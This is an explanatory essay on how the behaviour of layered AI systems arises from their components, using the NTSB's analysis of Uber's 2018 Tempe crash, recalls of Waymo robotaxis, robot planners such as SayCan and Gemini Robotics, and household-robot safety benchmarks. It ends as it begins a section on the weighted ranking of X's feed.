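Uber's software drove a modified Volvo XC90 along routes the company had mapped, while an employee in the driver's seat watched the road and was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes how the software turned sensor readings into driving commands.

The software first classified objects by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It tracked each object, estimated its speed and heading, and labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

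Path prediction then used the object's label and its tracking history (its earlier positions) to estimate where it would go. Most labels came with a presumed goal. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could project the person's movement from their speed while it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Whenever an object's label changed, path prediction stopped using positions recorded before the change.

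Hazard avoidance compared these predicted paths with the car's own plan and usually made small changes to speed or steering. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate of change in braking, above 5 m/s³. Limiting jerk keeps a car from braking abruptly.

In an emergency, the software began "action suppression". It withheld the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. If the hazard remained after that second and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

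Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because of false alarms. An experimental system often detects hazards that don't exist, and braking hard for each one is also dangerous.

### The last six seconds

The car's sensors worked on the night of the crash. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. The NTSB's timeline shows how the software classified her during those seconds.

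| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
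| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software relabeled her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to use her recent positions, it predicted the wrong direction, because it assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following the lane. It never labeled her a pedestrian, the only label that could have led it to project a path across the road.

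At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, so it recognised an emergency and began action suppression. A second later she was still in the car's path. Preventing the collision would have required harder braking than the limits allowed, so the software sounded the alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

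The car had already begun to slow before the emergency, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. Because of a communication delay, the data do not show whether the gradual slowdown had started by the time the operator took over.

### How local rules became a policy

Each rule is defensible on its own. Discarding an object's history when its label changes makes sense if the new label means the software had confused two objects, such as a parked car and a cyclist emerging from behind it. Waiting a second before braking hard avoids many needless stops. Reserving hard braking for collisions it can prevent also limits abrupt manoeuvres, and Uber expected the operator to handle the rest.

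Together, the rules produced a different policy. If a person crossed away from a crosswalk and the software kept reclassifying them, the car continued at nearly full speed until it could no longer stop within its limits, and for that reason it then did not brake hard. The first rule helped create the situation in which the third prevented hard braking. This policy was not part of any purpose Uber had stated for the car. The company even trained its operators to expect pedestrians to cross mid-block.

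The sceptic's view, that a system's goal is the objective of the component that picks the action, works fairly well here. Hazard avoidance was that component, and anyone who read its rules would have learned that the car would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, which should have prompted questions. But they would probably have pictured a sudden emergency, such as someone running out from behind a parked van. They could not have learned from the rules that the car could detect a person nearly six seconds before impact and still treat the collision as unavoidable, because that depended on classification and path prediction.

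The fleet's driving record would not have revealed it either. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, the NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving the company's test cars in autonomous mode, across all its test sites. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, including 25 rear-end collisions. The test car struck something in only two, hitting a bent post in one and a parked car in the other after the operator swerved. An observer inferring the system's goals from this record might well have concluded that the cars drove cautiously and that other drivers were the main danger.

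### What braking could have achieved

Some simple physics shows how much each rule mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and had about 22 metres left before the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have taken constant braking of

$$a=\frac{v_0^2}{2d}=\frac{19.3^2}{2\times 22}\approx 8.5\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

which is more than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² at once, its speed on reaching her would have been

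$$v=\sqrt{v_0^2-2ad}=\sqrt{19.3^2-2\times 7\times 22}\approx 8\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 18 mph.

This assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, which the jerk limit prohibited. If deceleration can rise by only 5 m/s³, the car's speed after $t$ seconds is $v_0-\tfrac{5}{2}t^2$ and it has travelled $v_0t-\tfrac{5}{6}t^3$ metres. It covers 22 metres in about 1.2 seconds and slows only to about 35 mph, because the brakes would need 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum.

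The same method gives results for other combinations. All the results are idealised because they ignore brake delay and treat the point of impact as fixed.

| Start of braking | Maximum braking | Jerk limit | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Gradual slowing | | 39 mph |
| 1.2 seconds before | 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| 1.2 seconds before | 7 m/s² | 20 m/s³ | 24 mph |
| 1.2 seconds before | 7 m/s² | None | 18 mph |
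| 1.2 seconds before | 9 m/s² (0.92 g) | None | Stops about 1 metre short |
| 2.6 seconds before | 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | Stops about 7 metres short |

Removing action suppression and letting the car brake for an unavoidable collision would therefore have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. Also relaxing the jerk limit would have made a much larger difference. At 18 mph a car has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph.

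The fifth row uses the average braking that local police found the car could achieve on that stretch of road. In theory, the car could have stopped just before reaching the pedestrian, but real brakes take time to build up force. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 15 mph.

The last row matters most for the question of goals, because correcting the path prediction would have prevented the crash with the braking rules unchanged. The software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. If it had predicted then that she would cross the car's path, the car could have stopped without exceeding either braking limit.

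These estimates are somewhat pessimistic because they fix the point of impact, whereas a slower car arrives later and gives the pedestrian more time to get clear. Volvo's simulations illustrate this with the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. Across 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the system would have begun braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, ran a track test with a moving dummy and a bicycle, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

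Uber and Volvo switched the Volvo system off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two braking systems.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

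This finding is a partial defence of Uber's design. If the operator counts as part of the system, the system did have a policy for emergencies, which was that the operator would brake. But the operator was supposed to act during the one second of action suppression, and the software sounded no alarm until that second was over.

The NTSB also considered the context of the operator's behaviour. People are very poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse when it seldom fails, a tendency known as automation complacency. Uber made monitoring harder about five months before the crash by reducing the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the division's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate oversight of operators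 as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, when drugs may have impaired her judgement.

Uber had assigned the most important emergency task to a component whose performance it hardly measured, even though it had the recordings it needed to do so.

### What Uber changed

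Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with new software. Path prediction now kept an object's history when its label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The company removed action suppression, let the car brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Engineers also changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car again carried two employees, and a camera system alerted them and their supervisor if the person driving looked away for several seconds.

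In its own simulation, Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Because this version also included other changes, the simulation does not show which repair led to the earlier braking. Like the arithmetic, the result suggests that the car needed better prediction more than stronger braking.

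Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression. However, it was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph, so it can wait longer before braking. The result therefore does not show that Uber could have removed action suppression at the higher speed.

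### Training the chain as one network

Uber fixed its rules one at a time, which works only for rules that engineers already know to be harmful. End-to-end training is meant to make many such rules unnecessary. Engineers let a network learn what information to pass from its early layers to its later ones, instead of choosing a few labels and deciding when to discard an object's history.

The simplest version is imitation learning. Engineers collect a large number of recordings, each with the sensor data and the path that a human driver then took. The network receives the sensor data and proposes a path, and training reduces the average distance between the two:

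$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_{i,t}-y_{i,t}\rVert^2.$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the position of the human-driven car $t$ steps into recording $i$, and $\hat y_{i,t}$ is the position the network proposed. Because every part of the network learns from this one score, a perception error matters only to the extent that it changes how the car drives. A separate classifier might lose the same number of points for mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle whether she was in the road or on the pavement. In an end-to-end network, the same mistake could worsen the score a great deal if she was in the road but would barely affect it if she was on the pavement. Training on a single score addresses the mismatch between component scores that made the car detector worse in the stereo-vision experiment.

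The written objective, though, is to drive like the people in the recordings. If they often roll through stop signs, a network that does the same scores well. Rare events also have little influence on the score. If 10 recordings in a million show someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night, and the network's error on each is 100 times the average, those 10 still add only about 0.1% to the total error.

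Developers can compensate by selecting the recordings, giving rare ones more weight, or continuing the training in simulation with reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for outcomes such as avoiding collisions and making progress. They then face the choice that Uber faced over false alarms. If a collision costs $C$ and a needless emergency stop costs $F$, a car that minimises expected cost should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds

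$$\frac{F}{C+F}.$$

With $C$ equal to 99 times $F$, for instance, it should brake at any probability above 1%. Uber handled the trade-off with rules that an investigator could read, such as the one-second delay. In a trained network, the data and the reward weights together determine the trade-off, and the network may apply a different threshold from the one its developers intended.

By 2025 the leading developers had all moved towards end-to-end training, according to their own descriptions, though they differ in how much of the system they keep separate. Tesla trains a large network, mainly on recordings of human driving, to turn camera images into steering and acceleration. The network can also produce a map of the occupied space around the car, which helps engineers check the network. A human driver must still supervise the version that Tesla sells to the public. Wayve, a British company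 that supplies carmakers, likewise trains one network to go from sensor data to a driving plan, and uses a separate model to generate artificial video of rare events for testing.

Nvidia's Alpamayo models propose a path and write a short explanation of the scene, and part of their training rewards explanations that are consistent with the path. In the Mercedes-Benz cars that use Nvidia's driving software, a conventionally engineered system runs alongside the learned one as a safety check.

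Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, keeps more of the older structure. One part of its model combines camera, lidar and radar data, another interprets unusual scenes, and a third predicts the movement of other road users and proposes a path. Waymo can train these parts together, using errors in the proposed path to correct perception as well. The model still outputs recognisable objects and road features, and a separate layer checks the proposed path before the car follows it.

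### What investigators would lose

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded a label and a predicted path for the woman at every step. With a single network, investigators might have had only the sensor data and the car's planned path. They could still have learned a lot by replaying the crash with small changes, such as removing the bicycle or moving the woman to a crosswalk. But they could not have found a line of code that discarded her earlier positions, and would have had to infer any similar fault from the results of the replays.

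The extra outputs that developers now add recover only part of this. A network might correctly draw a pedestrian on its map of the surroundings while the layers that choose the path make little use of that information. A written explanation can also fit the chosen path without having caused it. Both show what the network can output about a scene, but engineers need more tests to find out whether it uses that information to drive.

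Readable outputs are also only useful if somebody checks them. Uber's engineers could have seen the changing labels before the crash. The labels helped the NTSB because it knew which six seconds to examine.

### Recalls of newer systems

Recent recalls give some evidence of how newer systems fail. When a US carmaker or robotaxi company finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For Waymo, which owns its cars, a recall usually means a software update.

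In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to wait when a school bus shows flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains that the software also had features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

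This failure resembles the Tempe crash in that one sensible aim, not obstructing a school bus, overrode another, yielding to it. The filing adds that the features were not new, which suggests that a change elsewhere in the software made them a problem. It does not make clear whether engineers wrote these priorities as rules or the model learned them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that entered freeway construction zones because they did not recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* describes the 13 incidents behind the recall. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise. In San Francisco, seven drove between the cones marking a closed lane while avoiding other hazards.

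Waymo could separate recognition failures from errors in what the cars prioritized, which need different repairs. An outsider who saw only the 13 cars in closed lanes might have inferred a single fault, an inability to detect roadworks. Being able to tell such faults apart is a practical benefit of a system whose intermediate steps engineers can examine, even if they have trained many of its parts together.

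Recognising a hazard was not enough in another case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a Waymo car might detect a flooded lane it could not cross and slow down without stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company filed the recall after an empty car entered floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car could have scored perfectly on a test of flood detection alone. Older Waymo software had the opposite problem with smaller obstacles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers cars that had hit chains, gates and similar barriers, without causing injuries.

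Tesla's Full Self-Driving software offers the nearest comparison with a more fully end-to-end system. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that some had run red lights or entered the wrong lane while using the software. The investigation shows that training a system for one overall task does not guarantee that it will follow basic traffic rules. It is not evidence that single networks are more dangerous, because Tesla's cars had human supervisors and drove in different conditions from Waymo's, and neither recalls nor investigations measure crashes per mile.

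Waymo says that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers in comparable conditions. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. According to the company's statement in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. If so, it braked hard for a collision that it could not fully avoid, which Uber's software in the Tempe crash would not have done. Federal investigators were still examining the Santa Monica collision in November 2026.

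Waymo could describe a fault without being able to repair it reliably. In November 2026 California barred its cars from the state's freeways after more of them had entered construction zones. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) also reports the ban. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the country and issued another recall for closed lanes. A second recall on the same day concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

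The second recall followed a collision in which a car stopped at an officer's signal but failed to stay stopped when something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The reason may be quite different from Uber's discarded tracking history, but in both cases the right action depended on information from a moment earlier.

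NHTSA also reopened the school bus question to examine whether Waymo's late-2025 update had failed, because most of the violations in the new inquiry happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Waymo had clearly explained how two priorities conflicted, but regulators learned from the cars' behaviour on the road that they were still passing school buses.

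## Robots that combine a language model, vision and learned skills

Some newer robots write their next step in English before they move. This should make their goals easier to check than those of Uber's self-driving car, whose behavior the NTSB had to work out from logged labels and predicted paths. But one model often writes the step while another moves the arm, and engineers may have trained the two on quite different data, so the written step may not match what the arm does.

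### SayCan and its two scores

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system of this kind from Google that let a robot in an office kitchen act on loosely worded requests. A language model could not do this alone because it had no information about the robot or the room. If asked how a robot would fetch an apple, it might produce a plan to buy one at a nearby shop.

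The engineers therefore gave the language model a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". The model does not write an answer. It scores how likely each skill's description $\ell$ is to come next in a dialogue where a robot lists its steps for the request $i$. A second model, the value function, uses the camera image to estimate how likely the robot is to complete each skill from its current state $s$. Engineers trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot then performs the skill with the highest product

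$$p(\text{success}\mid s,\ell)\times p(\ell\mid i).$$

SayCan adds the chosen skill to the dialogue and scores the whole list again, until the winning option is "done".

Suppose someone asks an invented robot of this type to clean up a spill.

| Skill | Language model's score | Success score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vacuum cleaner | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
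| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model gives the vacuum cleaner the highest score, but the robot is bad at using it, so the robot picks up the sponge. If a bottle partly hides the sponge and lowers its success score to 0.30, the sponge's product drops to 0.090 and the robot goes to the table instead. The language model's scores have not changed, though an onlooker might conclude that the robot had misunderstood the request.

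### What the product stands for

The product of the two scores has a clear meaning if both are calibrated probabilities. Ahn and colleagues assume that a skill the robot fails to complete never advances the request, and that a completed skill advances it with a probability equal to the language model's score. The product is then the probability that attempting a skill advances the request, and the robot's goal is to choose the skill most likely to do so. This goal does not account for damage, so a failed attempt that knocks over a second drink counts the same as one that does nothing.

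The language model's score is a prediction about text. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling in a skill's name, or "a" in place of "an", could distort the scores. The scores for apples were also distorted if every example in the prompt was about apples. None of these details affects whether a skill would help the user.

The success scores also needed adjustment by hand. For picking things up, the engineers treated a raw value $v$ of 0.2 as impossible and 0.5 as certain, and rescaled everything between them:

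$$p_{\text{pick}}=\frac{v-0.2}{0.5-0.2}.$$

The engineers gave "put down" a fixed score of 1.0 because the language model was good enough at suggesting it only after a pick. The score for going somewhere depended on distance, on a scale of 0 to 100 metres, so it would hardly vary within a kitchen. The value function for picking described a different policy from the one that moved the arm. The arm's policy imitated human operators, while the value function came from a policy that the engineers had trained by reinforcement learning on the same skills.

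Constants like these can change what the robot does even when the room and both trained models stay the same. If the raw value for the sponge is 0.38, the formula gives a success score of 0.60 and a product of 0.18, and the robot picks up the sponge. If the engineers had set the upper limit at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same raw value would give a success score of 0.30 and a product of 0.09, and the robot would go to the table.

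"Done" had a fixed success score of 0.1, so that the robot would stop when no skill was feasible. If the language model gives "done" a score of 0.80, multiplying the two scores gives only 0.08. A trip to the table with a language model score of 0.10 and a success score of 0.95 gets 0.095, so the robot goes to the table even though the language model scored "done" eight times as high.

Without calibration, the product is not the probability of anything, and maximising it serves no stated goal. The sceptic could describe the returns system as minimising cost, which the shop cared about. It is just as accurate to describe the robot as maximising the product, but that is not something its user or engineers want.

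Engineers can calibrate part of such a system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a planner that scores several candidate actions, including "none of these". A method called conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to set a cut-off score, so that the candidates that pass it include a correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If several pass, the robot can ask a person. The guarantee does not cover physical safety, and engineers must validate it again when conditions change.

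### How often SayCan succeeded

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests. Three people judged whether the chosen skills could fulfil each request, and three judged from the robot's behaviour whether it had done so. Success required at least two of the three votes.

| Setting | Correct plan | Request carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the skills were developed | 84% | 74% |
| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |

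When they removed the success scores and let the language model choose alone, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%.

The paper attributes 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the success scores. The language model often stopped too early on long tasks, such as after bringing one object out of two, and it handled negation badly, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. The two shares add up to 100%, so they presumably leave out cases where the robot chose the right skill but failed to carry it out. Such cases explain most of the gap between planning and execution, which was 10 percentage points in the mock kitchen and 21 in the real one. In a further test with drawers, every plan was correct but the robot carried out only 33% of them, often because it did not open the drawer wide enough.

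Errors are also harder to attribute than the percentages suggest, because the robot's choice depends on both scores. For example, when the robot goes to the table instead of picking up the half-hidden sponge, raising either of the sponge's scores from 0.30 to 0.32 would correct the error.

Replacing this system's older language model, FLAN, with the larger PaLM raised the share of correct plans from 70% to 84% and the share of completed requests from 61% to 74%. Execution got worse in only one of the seven groups of requests, by one request out of 15. Improving one model in a chain can therefore make the whole system worse, but this is far from inevitable.

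### Planners and action models

SayCan's robot could only perform the skills on its list. Current systems replace the list with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands directly. A second model, usually larger and slower, does the planning.

Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that pairs a planner with an action model. The planner is a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, that DeepMind optimised for spatial reasoning, task planning and judging how far a task has progressed. DeepMind trained the action model on recordings of three kinds of robot doing thousands of tasks, along with text, images and video from the internet.

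The planner sends instructions to the action model in ordinary English. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can look up the weather forecast and then tell the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model breaks this instruction into steps of a few seconds each, and can write notes for itself, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it moves.

DeepMind kept this division in the successors it announced that July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new planner can pass its instructions to any action model. They also tested it with a person steering the robot remotely in place of the action model. The same plan can therefore go to components with very different training, so an auditor who has studied the planner still has to find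 out what is attached to it.

The planner also decides when a step is finished, so a robot with a sensible written plan can still move on to the next step too soon. Hansen and Xu report that the planner placed video frames in the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time, better than the systems it was compared with, and identified the moment of a key event with 91.3% accuracy.

*Helix*, a robot control system from the US company Figure, combines two models. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, pretrained on internet data, interprets the scene and the user's command seven to nine times a second. It passes a list of numbers, called a latent vector, to a much smaller model that issues motor commands 200 times a second. Figure trained the two models end to end on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely. The vector therefore came to carry whatever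 information helped reproduce the operators' movements, and the training did not require that people be able to read it.

To pair the recordings with written commands, Figure used another model to generate, from each clip, the instruction that would have produced the behaviour. These commands are inferred goals in the sense used earlier, because they were attributed to the operator afterwards by an observer, in this case the model. If an operator moved a cup around a laptop on the way to the shelf, a label such as "put the cup on the shelf" would omit that the operator took care to avoid the laptop. The robot might still learn to take that care from the movements, but nobody could tell from the command.

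Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third, faster model for balance and coordination, which learned in simulation from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. The model replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An investigator could have read any rules in that code, as the NTSB read Uber's.

### Where the safety rules sit

Many of the safety rules in DeepMind's robots are in or near the planner. Gemini's content policies govern what the robot says, and the planner has to recognise hazards such as a box too heavy to lift or liquid on the floor. It can also call on lower-level systems, for example to avoid a collision. Hansen and Xu report that the 2026 planner stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada describes a benchmark that DeepMind introduced to test whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to its tools and asks for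 human help when it is uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is still a research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Figure's two announcements mention safe and stable motion but describe no separate layer of safety rules.

Engineers can also put a rule below the action model, where it applies to every command. *VLSA* (2025) presents a layer of this kind, AEGIS. If $u_0$ is the command from the action model and $h$ is a safety margin that stays positive while the robot is clear of an obstacle, the layer in effect solves

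$$\min_u \lVert u-u_0\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ sets how fast it may shrink. With $\alpha(h)=2h$ per second, an arm 10 centimetres from a vase could approach at no more than 20 centimetres per second, and at 1 centimetre it would have to slow to 2. In tests with obstacles the layer reduced collisions and also helped the robot complete more tasks.

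*Physical AI* argues that checks on a plan cannot replace protection at this level, because conditions can change after the check. Such protection cannot replace checks on the plan either. A limit on distance, for example, does not stop a robot from gently putting a metal bowl in a microwave, and it can protect only objects the robot has detected.

A layer like AEGIS also poses a problem for the sceptic's view, which takes the goal from the component that picks the action. The layer settles the final motor command, but its objective is to change the command it receives as little as possible. That objective would be the same whether the robot was loading a dishwasher or emptying the cupboards onto the floor. The sceptic therefore has to look for the goal in the action model or the planner, and needs a reason to choose one over the other.

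### Stating a constraint and keeping to it

An auditor might try to check a robot's goals by asking its planner what would be dangerous in a given room. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) tested whether such answers match what the planner does. It had the same multimodal models answer questions about household hazards and then plan tasks in which they had to deal with those hazards. In categories where a model answered more than half of the questions correctly, it consistently did much worse at removing the hazards than at answering questions about them. Task performance stayed roughly level as accuracy on the questions rose, and larger models generally showed less agreement between the two.

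The models' answers sometimes also included hazards that were not there, and their plans often did not address these hazards either. Plans based on those answers would have included steps to deal with them, so errors in vision alone do not explain the failure.

*IS-Bench* (2025) measures how often a planner completes household tasks and how often it does so while meeting every safety condition. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. In nearly half of all tasks, it reached the goal but broke at least one safety condition. Prompting models to reason about safety first made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, the models mostly followed them, which suggests that their main weakness was in noticing the risks.

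The two findings are compatible. A planner may follow the rule "turn off the stove before leaving" when it is part of the task, but ignore the stove without that rule, even if it would mention the danger when asked. An auditor therefore gets better evidence from the planner's instructions than from its answers in an interview. However, both benchmarks test only the planner, and a robot can still break a rule that its planner has correctly included.

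*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretrained robot policies on a simulated arm in 97 tasks, each of which could be completed safely or unsafely. In one task, the arm has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle leans on the can. If the policy grabs the can immediately, the bottle falls over, but an ordinary benchmark would still record a success because the can reaches the plate.

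Luo and colleagues split the usual success rate into two parts:

$$\text{success rate}=\text{safe success rate}+\text{unsafe success rate}.$$

A policy that completes 80 tasks out of 100, 30 of them unsafely, has a success rate of 80% and a safe success rate of 50%. Luo and colleagues also count violations in failed attempts, but warn that a policy can keep this number low by hardly moving. The tasks cover hazards present at the start, unsafe contact along the way, and objects left unstable at the end. To check for unstable objects, the simulation runs for five more seconds. Luo and colleagues found that policies often completed a task while violating its safety condition, and that different policies failed at different stages.

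Some violations are too brief to appear in any written plan. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows a robot that completes its task but exceeds the permitted contact force for less than one control step. A robot could therefore crack a glass even if its plan is faultless.

### How much a written plan tells an outsider

Written plans help engineers find which part of a robot failed. In long tasks with *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, DeepMind could tell whether a failure came from a wrong instruction, a step that ended at the wrong time, or a movement that went wrong. It compared its specialised planner with an ordinary Gemini model, using the same action model for both.

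| Type of failure | Ordinary Gemini as planner | Specialised planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Such a division was impossible for the caption about the blender, and it is imperfect here too, because failed movements became rarer even though the action model had not changed. The better planner may have given instructions that were easier to carry out, or the difference may be chance, since the test used only eight kinds of task.

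The planner's instruction also has an advantage over the written explanations that some end-to-end driving networks produce, because the action model receives the instruction as an input. But according to *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), the target positions a planner sends may have almost no effect on the movement, because the action model also receives the camera images and the user's original command. The risk is greatest when each scene in the training data had only one destination. If the mug always went on the shelf, the action model could learn to move toward the shelf whenever it received an image of a mug, whatever the plan specified.

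The notes that an action model writes for itself have a similar weakness. DeepMind's report claims that they let people predict the robot's next steps, but gives a single example, in which a humanoid drops a bottle near its left hand and then writes that it will pick the bottle up with that hand. The usual training method does not ensure that the robot's movements match its notes. *Do What You Say* (2025) points out that such models learn to copy demonstrations and receive no reward for matching their own written subgoal, so they may act on a different one. The paper's method compares several possible movements while the robot is running and prefers those whose outcome would satisfy the written subgoal.

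There is some indirect evidence that the mismatch matters in practice. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) started with a robot model that succeeded on 39.2% of the tasks in one benchmark. Training it to write out its planned movements and target positions raised this to 47.5%. Additional training to make the movements agree with the writing raised it to 51.8%, about a third of the total gain. On a second benchmark, the two kinds of training together produced a smaller gain, from 68.6% to 75.5%. If the movements had already followed the text closely, the additional training should have had little left to improve. But these success rates do not show how often the robot departed from what it had written.

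An outsider can test whether a robot's actions follow its plan by changing the plan and keeping the scene the same. If the instruction changes from the red cup to the blue one and the arm still reaches for the red one, the plan is a poor guide to that robot's goal. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* makes this test more exact by comparing the effect of a changed target with the random variation between repeated runs of the action model. With Helix, an outsider can vary the user's command but has no written plan to compare with the robot's actions, because the message between the two models is a list of numbers.

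## Social media feeds ranked by a weighted sum of predictions

A social media feed can be much easier for outsiders to understand than Helix, because some feeds combine their models' predictions with a short formula. Outsiders can learn little from the list of numbers that passes between Helix's two models. Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) have both ranked posts by users' likely reactions, giving each reaction a weight chosen by the company. X has published its weights. If outsiders can read any system's goal from the component that picks its actions, they should be able to do so with these feeds.

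### From millions of posts to 35

X (2026) describes the stages of its "For You" feed in the documentation of its public code. The first is candidate retrieval, which gathers posts that might be worth showing. A component called Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches for posts by strangers. It turns the user's history into one list of numbers, $u$, and each post into another, $v$, and keeps the posts with the highest value of

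$$u\cdot v=\sum_k u_k v_k,$$

which tends to be high when the two lists have a similar pattern. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

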